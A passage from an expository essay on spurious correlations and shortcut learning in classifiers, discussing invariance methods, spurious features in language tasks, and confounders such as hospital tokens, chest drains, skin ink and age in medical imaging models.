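Ordinary datasets contain only one of the two pictures, so nobody can check the condition directly. Veitch and colleagues instead derive statistical patterns that every invariant model must show. The pattern depends on the direction of the arrows. A film reviewer's rating shapes the text of the review, so there the label causes the input. Readers vote on whether a product review is helpful after reading it, so there the input causes the label. In the film case, the model's output must be independent of *Z* among examples with the same label. In the helpfulness case, if a common cause links *Z* to the label, the output must be independent of *Z* overall:

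$$f(X) \perp Z \mid Y \ \ \text{(label causes input)} \qquad\qquad f(X) \perp Z \ \ \text{(input causes label)}$$

The choice matters in the boat calculation, where 90% of the training pictures with water showed a boat, compared with 10% of those without. A perfect classifier would answer "boat" far more often when there was water, so it would break the condition on the right even if it never used the water. It would still satisfy the condition on the left.

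The experiments support this. In one, the researchers replaced common words such as "the" with odd strings such as "thexxxxx" in some product reviews, so that the strings correlated with the review score, making them a close textual counterpart to the horse tag. They then swapped the strings and counted how often the predicted score changed. With a training penalty for breaking the correct condition, the rate fell to 1.4%. With a penalty for breaking the other condition, the best rate was 2.8%, and strong versions of that penalty greatly reduced accuracy. In another experiment, in which the model predicted whether a product was clothing, the penalty for breaking the wrong condition made the model more sensitive to changes in sentiment.

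All this assumes that someone has already chosen *Z*. Veitch and colleagues say that whether a dependence is spurious is a "problem-specific judgement", and that using a film's genre to predict a review's sentiment may be reasonable in one application and unreasonable in another. Their condition defines precisely what ignoring the water means, but the makers still have to decide whether the model should ignore it.

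Invariance can also exclude evidence that is useful everywhere. Veitch and colleagues prove that an invariant model has to discard any part of the input that depends on both the label and *Z*. A boat's wake, for example, depends on both the boat and the water. A classifier that is invariant to the water therefore can't use the wake, although a wake is good evidence of a boat wherever it appears.

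### Cows in two countries

In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues try to identify unreliable features from the data instead of asking people to name them. They imagine a classifier that must tell cows, mostly photographed on grass, from camels, mostly photographed in deserts. In one country 80% of the cow pictures show green pasture, and in another 90% do. Developers usually shuffle all their pictures together, which hides this difference. If they keep the two countries' pictures separate, they can see that the link between cows and grass varies.

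The method looks for a representation Φ of the picture such that a single classifier on top of it is the best possible one in every environment, meaning every set of pictures collected under different conditions. For the usual measures of error, this amounts to

$$\mathbb{E}[Y^{e} \mid \Phi(X^{e}) = h] = \mathbb{E}[Y^{e'} \mid \Phi(X^{e'}) = h]$$

for any two environments *e* and *e′* and any value *h* that occurs in both. In plain words, the same value of the representation must make a cow equally likely in both countries. A representation that records only whether there is grass will usually fail.

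Arjovsky and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits. The task was to tell low digits from high ones, but the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so the digit's shape matched the label 75% of the time. They also coloured the digits red or green. Colour matched the label in 80% of the pictures in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

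| Training | Accuracy in training environments (%) | Accuracy in test environment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Ordinary, with colour removed | 73.5 | 73.0 |

Their method came close to ignoring the colour without anyone telling it to. But the full condition is hard to optimise, so practical versions use a simplified one. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) analyses a stripped-down version of the coloured digits and finds cases in which the simplified condition fails. When shape was right 90% of the time and colour 80% or 75%, the simplified method had a test loss of 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.18 for a truly invariant model. All three gave the same yes-or-no answers, so the extra loss came from misplaced confidence. *The Risks of Invariant Risk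 Minimization* (2020) proves that a model can nearly satisfy the practical objective and still behave like an ordinarily trained one when the test environment differs enough from the training environments.

Even a perfect version's verdicts would depend on the training environments. If water appeared in 90% of boat pictures in one photo library and 80% in another, the strict condition would generally rule water out, although it would be good evidence in both. Arjovsky and colleagues accept this loss because they want to minimise the worst error over every possible environment, even one in which the Sun is switched off. A photo library is unlikely to face changes that extreme. The horse tag, by contrast, could pass if both training environments took the same share of their pictures from the same horse-themed collection. Arjovsky and colleagues also informally define a correlation as spurious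 when we don't expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past, which is closer to the deployment view than to the test of changing the feature.

### A director's name and the word "not"

In language tasks, researchers also call some features spurious even though a model can't ignore them altogether, such as the word "not". One common task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The people who wrote the examples often made contradictions by negating the first sentence, so "not" became a strong clue. Veitch and colleagues used the presence of negation words as *Z* in one experiment, and their penalty greatly improved accuracy on the hardest groups of examples with little loss of accuracy overall.

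Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separate such features from irrelevant ones with two measures from the theory of causation. Take a text with a feature *x*, a label *y* and remaining words *c*. Write *Y<sub>x</sub>* for the label that the text would have with the feature in place, and *Y<sub>x′</sub>* for the label that it would have with something else, *x′*, there instead. The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that the label would change if we replaced the feature:

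$$\text{PN} = P\big(Y_{x'} \neq y \mid x, c, y\big)$$

The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that adding the feature to a text that lacks it and has a different label, *y′*, would produce the label *y*:

$$\text{PS} = P\big(Y_{x} = y \mid x', c, y'\big)$$

A review that calls Spielberg's new film brilliant is positive, and it stays positive with another director's name. Adding his name to a bad review doesn't make it good. The name's probability of necessity (PN) and probability of sufficiency (PS) are both close to zero. In another example, the sentence "The differential will not grow" contradicts an earlier statement that the differential adds up to a hefty sum over time. Replacing "not" with "also" removes the contradiction, so "not" has a high PN here. Its PS is low because adding "not" to an arbitrary pair of sentences usually doesn't create a contradiction.

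Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as 1 − PS (probability of sufficiency), averaged over contexts, so both the director's name and "not" count as spurious. They admit that this may be too strict for language, where context can modify the effect of almost anything. The useful part of their proposal is that it separates spurious features a model should ignore, such as the director's name, from those it should use together with the surrounding words, such as "not".

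This also affects how to test a model. A tester only has to change the name and check whether the answer stays the same. Changing "not" should often change the answer, so the tester has to keep it and vary the rest. The HANS dataset does this for word overlap, another necessary feature. In each of its sentence pairs, the words of the second sentence also occur in the first, but the second follows from the first in only some pairs.

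Joshi and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large, a language model, on the standard MNLI dataset. It got 56.2% right on the HANS pairs in which the second sentence did not follow from the first, and 93.6% on similar high-overlap pairs from MNLI. The HANS score may overstate how heavily the model relied on overlap, because HANS also contains constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as "Probably the artists saw the authors", and some of the errors may come from unfamiliar grammar. The same caution applies to a test on boats in the desert, which would introduce unfamiliar light and ground as well as remove the water.

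They then tried two common remedies on overlap and on an irrelevant feature, two exclamation marks that they had added mostly to sentence pairs labelled neutral. One remedy was to balance the data by removing examples until the labels were equally common with and without each feature. They trained models on one of these groups and tested them on the other. Exclamation marks made little difference to accuracy, but models trained on high-overlap pairs did badly on low-overlap ones, even though overlap no longer predicted the label. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the two overlap groups require different knowledge. Someone who knows that "whole" means "entire" can handle many high-overlap pairs, while a low-overlap pair may require knowing that northern Canada is cold.

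The other remedy was to erase the feature from the model's internal representation by repeatedly removing whatever a simple classifier could use to detect it. Erasing the exclamation marks hardly affected accuracy. Erasing overlap caused a large drop in accuracy on high-overlap pairs in which the second sentence didn't follow from the first, which are the pairs debiasing is supposed to help. Without information about overlap, the model can't use the combinations of overlap and grammar that determine the answer.

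Overlap was no harder to recover from the representation after balancing, as one would expect if the model still needed it. The exclamation marks became much harder to recover after Joshi and colleagues removed examples, but one of the two other debiasing methods they tried didn't have this effect. So a model may stop relying on an irrelevant feature while its representation still encodes it.

### "Amazing" pizza

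Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take the stricter view that every correlation between a single feature and the label is spurious in tasks that require understanding language. Their example is "amazing", which usually appears in favourable film reviews but can also be sarcastic. They therefore want test data in which no word on its own makes either label more likely.

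They model the way real data depart from this ideal as a kind of rejection. Suppose that people collecting reviews discard a negative review containing "amazing" with probability *r* and look for another. If the word was uninformative to begin with, the share of the remaining "amazing" reviews that are positive is

$$P(\text{positive} \mid \text{amazing}) = \frac{1}{2-r}$$

If they discard half of these negative reviews, the share of positive reviews rises from 50% to 67%, and collecting more reviews in the same way won't lower it. Gardner and colleagues found a very large number of such links in a standard dataset, including some between labels and ordinary words such as "for" and "there".

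They also concede that using "amazing" makes sense if the goal is just to classify film reviews accurately. It is a mistake only if the goal is to test whether a machine understands how language expresses sentiment. Their claim is therefore best read as a standard for tests of understanding, which makes it a version of the view that the intended task decides.

Jacob Eisenstein, a co-author of the paper on counterfactual invariance, replies in *Informativeness and Invariance* with a toy example. Every sentence has a subject, a verb phrase and a description, as in "the pizza was delicious". In the reviews, 40% praise pizza, 40% criticise sushi, 10% criticise pizza and 10% praise sushi. The word "pizza" is informative because it predicts a positive review with 80% accuracy. But the label is invariant to the word, because replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in a sentence doesn't change whether the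 sentence is praise.

A word can also affect the label without correlating with it. Suppose the positive reviews are split evenly between "the food was delicious" and "the food wasn't disappointing", and the negative reviews between "the food was disappointing" and "the food wasn't delicious". Neither "wasn't" nor "delicious" predicts by itself whether a review is positive, so the data meet Gardner and colleagues' standard. Yet changing either word reverses the meaning. Testing for correlations with single words would therefore miss "wasn't" here, although it would flag "pizza" in the first collection.

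This is a strong objection to treating all such correlations alike. Eisenstein adds that it is easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but hard to imagine reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult. How often words appear together varies between collections more readily than their meanings do. He concludes that nobody can usefully define spuriousness without knowledge of the subject.

### What separates the tag from the water

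The tag and the water both resemble the director's name, because changing them does not change the correct label. A horse is still a horse without the tag, and a boat is still a boat out of the water. Adding the tag to a picture of a sports car does not produce a horse, and flooding a car park does not produce boats. PN and PS are therefore close to zero for both features, and the test classes both as spurious. This result may suit someone who wants a classifier to recognise boats themselves, but it gives no basis for rejecting the tag while accepting the water.

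The test also rejects features that nobody objects to. Tails and sails have a low PN because a horse with a docked tail is still a horse and a sailing boat without its sail is still a boat. Their PS is low too, since adding a tail to a car does not make it a horse. A defender can reply that we should test the animal's features together, because changing all of them would change the label, while changing the whole scene would not. This would make the tail legitimate evidence, but it requires deciding in advance which features belong to the animal, and that decision settles much of what the causal test was supposed to settle.

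What separates the tag from the water is how stable the mechanism behind each correlation is. The table compares them with the other examples.

| Feature and label | Does changing the feature change the label? | Why they go together | What would break the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, horse | No | One collection marked its horse pictures | Pictures from another source |
| Water, boat | No | People keep boats where they float | A camera in a boatyard |
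| Night-time light, tidal range | No | The moon affects both | Thick cloud |
| "Not", contradiction | Often | The meaning of the word | A change in English |

Eisenstein mentions that complex systems usually consist of fairly independent parts, and that new conditions tend to alter only a few of them. This helps explain why some links change more easily than others. The link between horses and tags depends on the copyright practice of one collection and on a crawler that happened to find it, and a new crawl could change either. The link between water and boats depends on buoyancy and on what people use boats for, which are much harder to change.

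Boats appear on water because they float, and that mechanism may be among the most stable in the dataset. But the correlation between boats and water in pictures is only as stable as the least stable part of the process that produces the pictures, which includes the choice of where to put the camera. If the pictures are taken in a boatyard, where boats sit on land, water is useless as evidence of a boat even though boats still float.

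Theories of robustness have to specify what may change. Veitch and colleagues' main guarantee assumes that the causal arrows and label proportions stay fixed, while hidden common causes and the selection of examples may vary. These assumptions are reasonable for many uses, but a boatyard that photographs few boats would violate the one about label proportions. The makers of a classifier can use causal knowledge to work out that a new source of pictures could make the tag unreliable as evidence, and that a new camera position could do the same to the water. To find out which of these changes will happen, they have to ask the people who will use the classifier.

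### A speck on the horizon

So far, "the true label" has meant what the pictured thing really is. But in most datasets, the label is what an annotator wrote after looking at the picture. Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with a dialogue between two students. One argues that image classification is causal because the pixels affect the annotator, who produces the label. The other replies that some labels come from elsewhere, such as a biopsy of the tumour that an X-ray shows.

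The difference matters for a distant speck at sea. An annotator may write "boat" only because the speck is on water, and would write "bird" or nothing if the same speck hung over a field. Suppose that one boat picture in ten shows only a speck, and that replacing the sea with a field would make annotators withdraw the label from 80% of the specks but never from a clear boat. The PN of water would then be 0.80 for specks but 0.08 over all boat pictures. For a speck, water is more like the word "not" than like a director's name, because the annotator needs the water to choose the label but also needs something in it to label.

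Such cases are a known problem in building benchmarks. The organisers of PASCAL annotated objects that people can't recognise in isolation but ignored them in the evaluation. VOC2007 (2007), the guide to the dataset, likewise leaves objects marked "difficult" out of its object counts. A score on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how well a classifier uses the water in the pictures where people need it most.

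A defender of the causal view can reply that an annotator's guess doesn't determine what the object is. If the photographer sailed closer and found a boat, it was a boat all along, whatever surrounded it. This is correct, and it makes the water spurious again, even though the picture and the classifier haven't changed. But the discovery adds no detail to the speck in the picture. A classifier that has only the picture must use the water to do much better than the people in Zhang and colleagues' experiment who saw the smallest objects without their surroundings.

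## Whether a correlation that holds in deployment can still be a shortcut

Someone who holds the deployment view accepts water as evidence of a boat if the two appear together wherever people use the classifier. People who judge by the task or by causal structure can still object. The dispute matters more in medicine, because medical images often show traces of what a hospital has already done. Such a trace may accompany a disease in every hospital and still be useless for detecting it in a patient whom nobody has diagnosed yet.

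### A token that reveals the hospital

The metal token in chest X-rays helps a network estimate how common pneumonia is, which is different from detecting who has it. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) studied 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems. According to the radiologists' reports, 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from a network in Indiana.

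The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a network scores a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training images | Test images | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | NIH | 0.750 |
| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 0.802 |
| Both | Both, pooled | 0.931 |
| Both | NIH only | 0.733 |
| Both | Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
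| Both | Indiana | 0.815 |

The large apparent gain from training on both hospitals came almost entirely from comparing images from one hospital with images from the other. Within each hospital, the network trained on both did about as well as a network trained on that hospital alone.

A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image does well on such comparisons. Let *a* be the share of pneumonia images that come from Mount Sinai, and *b* the share of the other images that do. Counting ties as half, the rule's AUC is

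$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a-b}{2}$$

Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pneumonia images and 20% of the others, which gives about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861.

To test whether the difference in prevalence was responsible, they assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had that rate, the network's AUC was 0.739 on new images from the two hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the two hospitals' images and fell to 0.641 on Indiana's. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of its images showed pneumonia, but reversing the imbalance also raised the AUC on the two hospitals' images and lowered it on Indiana's.

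Covering up the token would not have solved the problem. Another network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. The researchers also divided each image in a sample of NIH images into 49 regions, and most of the regions were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

Now suppose that only these two hospitals ever use the network and that their pneumonia rates never change. The link between token and disease then holds in deployment. Write *L* for what the lungs look like and *H* for the hospital:

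$$\frac{P(\text{pneumonia} \mid L, H)}{P(\text{no pneumonia} \mid L, H)} = \frac{P(\text{pneumonia} \mid H)}{P(\text{no pneumonia} \mid H)} \times \frac{P(L \mid \text{pneumonia}, H)}{P(L \mid \text{no pneumonia}, H)}$$

The first factor on the right is the same for every patient in a hospital, so it can't help a doctor there decide which patient to see first. It should affect how much evidence she needs before treating someone, but she already knows which hospital she works in and doesn't need the network to identify it. The token is legitimate evidence when an X-ray's origin is unknown. The pooled score of 0.931 doesn't measure how well the network distinguishes one patient from another in the same hospital. Measuring that would require testing within each hospital separately.

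The same problem can occur within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, 41.1% of portable X-rays from inpatient wards showed pneumonia, compared with 32.8% of those from the emergency department. A network distinguished the two departments' X-rays without error. The researchers later found that the departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the emergency images were stored with their colours inverted.

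### Shortcuts that survive a move to a new hospital

Testing at another hospital may not be enough to remedy such problems, though many people treat it as the solution. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) show why in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They copied the design of several early COVID-19 classifiers, which learned from positive images from one source and negative images from another. Their 408 positive images came from figures in publications and from websites, and their 112,120 negative images came from NIH. A classifier could therefore use any consistent difference between the sources to tell positive images from negative ones.

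The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Relevance maps often highlighted the markers that label the left or right side of the body. When the researchers swapped these markers between a COVID-19-negative image and a positive one, the predicted log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size rarely had such large effects.

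These markers fail the deployment test. DeGrave and colleagues also worried about the performance that remained when the networks were tested on X-rays from Spain. Patients' positions in the picture differed between positive and negative images in a similar way in both collections. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-rays through the body (front to back or back to front) in images from hospitals they had not trained on. If more men than women have COVID-19 in both places, a classifier can use sex to score above chance in both without detecting any lung disease.

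DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the COVID-19 classifier's performance came from genuine signs of the disease. That seems plausible, but it goes beyond their measurements. They showed that networks can recognise sex at a new hospital, but this does not establish how much the classifier relied on it.

Some of these problems have proved easier to remove than others. In 2021, *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* described networks that still learned differences between data sources from images cropped to the lungs. One possible explanation was a scanner that served only a COVID-19 ward. In 2023, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reported differences in sharpness and contrast between the positive and negative images of COVIDx, an open collection assembled by computer scientists. The same tests found none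 in three collections curated by medical professionals. This is encouraging, but testing for sharpness and contrast can't rule out differences in how patients were positioned.

If a hospital sends patients to the hypothetical scanner's ward after a positive test, the scanner's signature will predict COVID-19 for as long as the hospital keeps that arrangement. But the signature will only reflect a test result the hospital already has.

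### Chest drains and data leakage

The best evidence about features of this kind comes from pneumothorax, in which air collects around a lung and makes it collapse. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a network trained on the NIH images. A radiologist reviewed the network's errors and found that many of the cases it had missed had no drain. The radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax image in the test set by whether it showed a drain.

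About 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a chest drain. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. When the network flagged an image as pneumothorax, it was correct 90% of the time in the group with drains and 60% of the time in the group without. The network therefore performed worse on patients without drains, who needed the diagnosis most, because an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal while a treated one is usually harmless.

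If both groups are compared with the same negative images, the overall AUC is an average of the two figures, weighted by the share *q* of cases with a drain:

$$\text{AUC} = q \times 0.94 + (1-q) \times 0.77$$

When *q* is 0.80, the formula gives an AUC of 0.91, but the paper reports 0.87 overall, so the three figures probably don't come from exactly the same images. The formula still shows how the mix of patients can hide the problem. Among patients who have just arrived with chest pain, *q* is close to zero and the AUC is close to 0.77.

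The gap alone doesn't prove that the network used the drains, because cases without a drain might be harder to see. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also found that a hip-fracture network detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of subtle ones, with no comparable device involved. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) makes it less likely that visibility explains the gap. Its networks were more confident of a pneumothorax when a drain was present, even in images without a pneumothorax, where there was no collapsed lung to see. Adding and removing drains in otherwise identical images would be stronger evidence, because patients with drains may differ in other ways.

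Engineers would recognise this as a form of data leakage, which means that the data for building or testing a model contain information that will be missing when somebody needs the prediction. A familiar form occurs when X-rays of the same patient end up in both the training set and the test set. Zech and colleagues prevented this at NIH and Mount Sinai by keeping all of a patient's images in one set. With chest drains, the leaked information is a consequence of the diagnosis itself. If *t* is the moment when a doctor has to decide and *t*′ is a later moment, after treatment, the two quantities to compare are

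$$P(Y \mid X_{t}) \ \ \text{(what the doctor needs)} \qquad\qquad P(Y \mid X_{t'}) \ \ \text{(what the test measures)}$$

where *Y* is the diagnosis and *X* the image. In a table of patient records, an engineer might notice a column called "drain inserted" and ask when staff filled it in. An X-ray has no such column, so the information gets in unnoticed. The network can then do very well only after a doctor has made the diagnosis, much as Hans needed a questioner who knew the answer.

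The labels can make this worse. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that the labels in the NIH collection came from written reports, and that some images taken after treatment are still labeled positive for pneumothorax. The label may then mean that the patient recently had a pneumothorax, and a chest drain is strong evidence of that. The study therefore repeated its main experiment on a collection in which a radiologist had outlined every pneumothorax.

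Drains can still be useful evidence for other purposes. A researcher looking for old pneumothorax cases in a hospital's archive could sensibly search for drains, because the goal is to find diagnoses that doctors have already made. The correlation is the same for an emergency doctor, but that doctor still has to make the diagnosis.

### The patient at the moment of decision

People who hold the deployment view have a good reply to the case of the drains. They can say that a diagnostic model should be judged on patients at the moment when a doctor has to decide. These patients don't have drains yet, so the correlation fails for them. The same reply covers the scanner on the COVID-19 ward. The evidence we need is therefore a test on images taken before treatment, labeled with what doctors found out later.

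However, a hospital might run the network on every X-ray it takes, including those of patients who already have drains. If 80% of the pneumothorax images in deployment show a drain, the deployment distribution looks much like the test set, and drains predict pneumothorax well there. To exclude those patients, a defender of the deployment view has to say that predictions for them don't matter because nobody needs them. That argument appeals to what the model is for, so the deployment view then depends on the view that the intended task decides whether a feature is a shortcut.

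Pen marks on skin are a harder case for the reply. Clinicians often outline suspicious spots in ink. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, studied how violet surgical ink affects a network approved as a medical device in Europe. They used three sets of images, each showing 130 moles and melanomas. Ink beside harmless moles raised the network's melanoma scores, and the network wrongly flagged significantly more of these moles as melanomas.

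This shows that the network responded to ink, but not how well ink predicts melanoma in a clinic. A later study, *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images*, suggests that doctors may outline the more suspicious lesions. In *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026) searched a standard collection of 25,331 skin images and found ink in 621, rulers in 3,445 and dark corners or borders in 9,187. They do not break these counts down by diagnosis, but other researchers could, using the published masks that show where each artifact is. According to *CAMEO* (2026), Bissoto and colleagues found that skin classifiers stayed accurate even after the lesion was removed from the image, which suggests that ink, rulers, hair and borders can all help predict the label.

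Doctors insert a chest drain after diagnosing a collapsed lung, but they may mark a suspicious mole before diagnosing it. If a doctor marks the mole, photographs it and then asks the network for an opinion, the ink is already in the image the network receives. The ink may also be good evidence of cancer, because the doctor's suspicion is often right. The correlation between ink and cancer would then hold in deployment.

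But the doctor already knows which moles she suspects. Suppose that 10% of moles in her clinic are melanomas, that she marks 60% of the melanomas and 20% of the harmless moles, and that the appearance of one marked mole has a likelihood ratio of 2. Suppose also that the mark and the mole's appearance are independent once the diagnosis is known.

| What goes into the estimate | Odds of melanoma | Probability |
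|---|---|---|
| Clinic's average | 1/9 | 0.10 |
| Average and the doctor's suspicion | 1/3 | 0.25 |
| Average, suspicion and appearance | 2/3 | 0.40 |
| The same, with the suspicion counted twice | 2 | 0.67 |

A network that uses the ink can correctly report 0.40. But this answer will mislead a doctor who takes it as a second opinion based only on the skin, because she will combine it with her own suspicion and arrive at 0.67.

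Zech and colleagues describe a similar danger with portable scanners, which hospitals use for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. A network could learn that portable images show pneumonia more often. They warn that models using such features "may even generalize well but ultimately have limited clinical utility". The type of scanner is known before the diagnosis, and sicker patients will presumably always need portable ones more often, so testing on the patients the model will be used for won't expose the problem. *ShortKit-ML*, a 2026 toolkit for detecting shortcuts in medical images, cites earlier work in which the scanner model strongly predicted hip fractures.

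For these features, asking whether the network adds anything to what its user knows is more useful than asking whether the correlation holds. Researchers can test this by comparing patients who have the same kind of scan or the same degree of suspicion, or by checking whether doctors make better decisions with the network than without it. A defender of the deployment view could reasonably adopt this standard by evaluating the doctor and the network together, but that would extend the view beyond whether the network's own predictions are right.

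### Testing whether age is a shortcut

Age is harder to classify than a drain or a pen mark because it can be a real cause of disease. A model that estimates age from an X-ray may be using a risk factor properly, or it may be giving age too much weight and relying too little on evidence from the lungs. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines a shortcut as an effect of an attribute, such as age, that makes a model less fair without considerably improving its performance. The user decides how much improvement is considerable.

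Their method changes how much information about age a network contains and checks whether its fairness changes too. For effusion, which is fluid around the lungs, it works as follows:

1. Train a network to detect effusion. Then freeze everything except its last layer, and train a new last layer to estimate age. A small average error means that the network encodes age strongly. Always guessing the average age gave an error of 13.6 years, and a network trained only to estimate age gave 6.4.
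2. Measure how the network's errors vary with age. Fit one logistic regression to its yes-or-no answers for patients with effusion and another for patients without, using age as the only predictor. If the slopes are *β*₁ and *β*₀, the unfairness score, which they call separation, is

$$s = \frac{|\beta_1| + |\beta_0|}{2}$$

3. Train many more networks that learn effusion and age together. A positive weight on the age task makes a network encode age more strongly, and a negative weight makes it encode age less. Brown and colleagues used 25 weights and trained five networks with each.
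4. Discard networks with an AUC below 0.8, and calculate the rank correlation between the age error and the unfairness score in the rest. If networks that encode less age are fairer, the correlation is negative, which indicates a shortcut.

A score of 0 means that error rates do not steadily rise or fall with age, and a score of 0.01 means that they change by roughly 10% per decade of life. Brown and colleagues also removed selected patients from the training data to strengthen or weaken the link between age and effusion. They then applied the method to acne in a network for skin conditions.

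| Condition and training data | Age difference between patients with and without it | Correlation | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original data | 3.1 years | −0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, link strengthened | 11.2 years | −0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Effusion, ages roughly matched | about 0 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Acne | 18.6 years | −0.18 | 0.075 |

The effusion results are what a working test should produce, since the signal grew when the researchers strengthened the link and disappeared when they removed it. They also show that a network can encode age without misusing it. Among networks with an age error of about nine years, those trained on the matched data had an average unfairness score of 0.0016, compared with 0.0384 for those trained on the data with the strengthened link.

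The acne result is less clear. The network missed acne much more often in older patients, and Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut was probably not the main reason. They suggest that acne might look different in older people or that the labels might be less reliable. But the correlation of −0.18 is close to the −0.22 that counted as evidence of a shortcut for effusion. The *p*-value also depends on how many networks the researchers train, and the same correlation among 200 networks would have fallen below the usual threshold of 0.05. It is safer to say that the test found no clear shortcut for acne than that it ruled one out.

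Brown and colleagues note that the method detects shortcuts but does not measure how much harm they do. It also needs a record of each patient's age, and enough patients of every age to measure fairness reliably. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) makes the related point that comparing groups by recorded attributes can't reveal failures that depend on unrecorded image properties.

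### When a stable feature is unfair

The test shows whether unfairness depends on age, but deciding whether age is a shortcut also requires judging how much accuracy matters. In the original effusion data, networks that encoded less age information were slightly fairer and less accurate. Someone who considers that loss important could say the network was using age properly.

Sometimes there is no such trade-off. Brown and colleagues also tested whether networks that detect an enlarged heart relied on patients' self-reported race (Black or White). Networks that encoded race more strongly were less fair, and some of the fairer networks were as accurate as the original. In that case, someone who cares only about accuracy in deployment has no reason to prefer the original, and fairness is a good reason to replace it.

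The conflict is real when the feature carries information that the rest of the image lacks. Suppose a disease affects 20% of older patients and 5% of younger ones, these rates are stable, and doctors follow up anyone whose probability of disease is above 0.30. An older and a younger patient have X-rays that look equally suspicious, with a likelihood ratio of 3. Their correct probabilities are 0.43 and 0.14, so only the older patient gets a follow-up. A younger patient needs a likelihood ratio above about 8.1 to get one, while an older patient needs only about 1.7. The disease will therefore go undetected more often in younger people who have it than in older people who have it, even though every probability is correct.

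Restricting the test to patients at the moment of decision doesn't help here, because age is known at that moment and predicts the disease. Age also isn't clearly irrelevant to the task, and may even be a cause of the disease. The objection to using age is about which patients bear the errors, a ground that Bell and Wang call harmfulness. Brown and colleagues give as examples men with breast cancer and people with dark skin who have melanoma. Sex and skin tone do predict these diseases, but relying on them can make a model more likely to miss patients who don't fit the pattern.

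A defender of the deployment view can respond by giving some errors more weight, so that missing disease in a young patient counts for more than an unnecessary follow-up. This can change the decision, but the distribution can't supply the weights. There is also a case for leaving the unequal error rates alone, because lowering the threshold for younger patients would find more of the sick ones but also send many healthy ones for scans or procedures that carry risks.

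Choosing a fairness measure involves a similar judgement. Separation requires error rates to be equal across ages, both among people with the disease and among people without it. Independence requires the model's answers to be unrelated to age. These standards have the same form as Veitch and colleagues' two conditions for ignoring the scene, with age in place of the water. Brown and colleagues chose separation because age may be linked to disease, in which case even a perfect model would violate independence. They think independence may suit attributes that have no known link to disease risk or are social constructs, where any use by the model is likely to be a shortcut.

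Calling the use of age in the two-patient example unfair seems clearer than calling it a shortcut. Testing on new patients can show whether the link between age and disease fails, and varying how strongly a network encodes age can show how much accuracy a fairer model would lose. Neither result determines how much accuracy to give up, so the hospital has to decide that with the patients who would be affected by the errors.

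## How to find out which kind a given feature is

A hospital can weigh a feature's benefits and harms only if it knows that its model uses the feature. Researchers often begin with relevance maps, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the horse tag. They used the maps to decide what to examine, but got better evidence from the edited pictures.

### What a relevance map responds to

A relevance map of a boat picture looks the same whether the classifier will be used in a photo library or a boatyard, so it can't show whether relying on the water is a good idea. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, question whether such maps show what a model relies on at all. They suspected that maps mostly highlight whatever stands out in a picture, such as bright areas and sharp edges.

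The researchers took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the collection. In the confounded version, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark in a fixed place near the top. In the balanced version, half the pictures of each animal had the watermark, so it did not help predict the label. The third version had no watermarks. They trained 25 networks on each version and tested every network on all three. The table gives the AUC for telling dogs from cats.

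| Trained on | Tested on confounded | Tested on balanced | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Balanced | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| No watermarks | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

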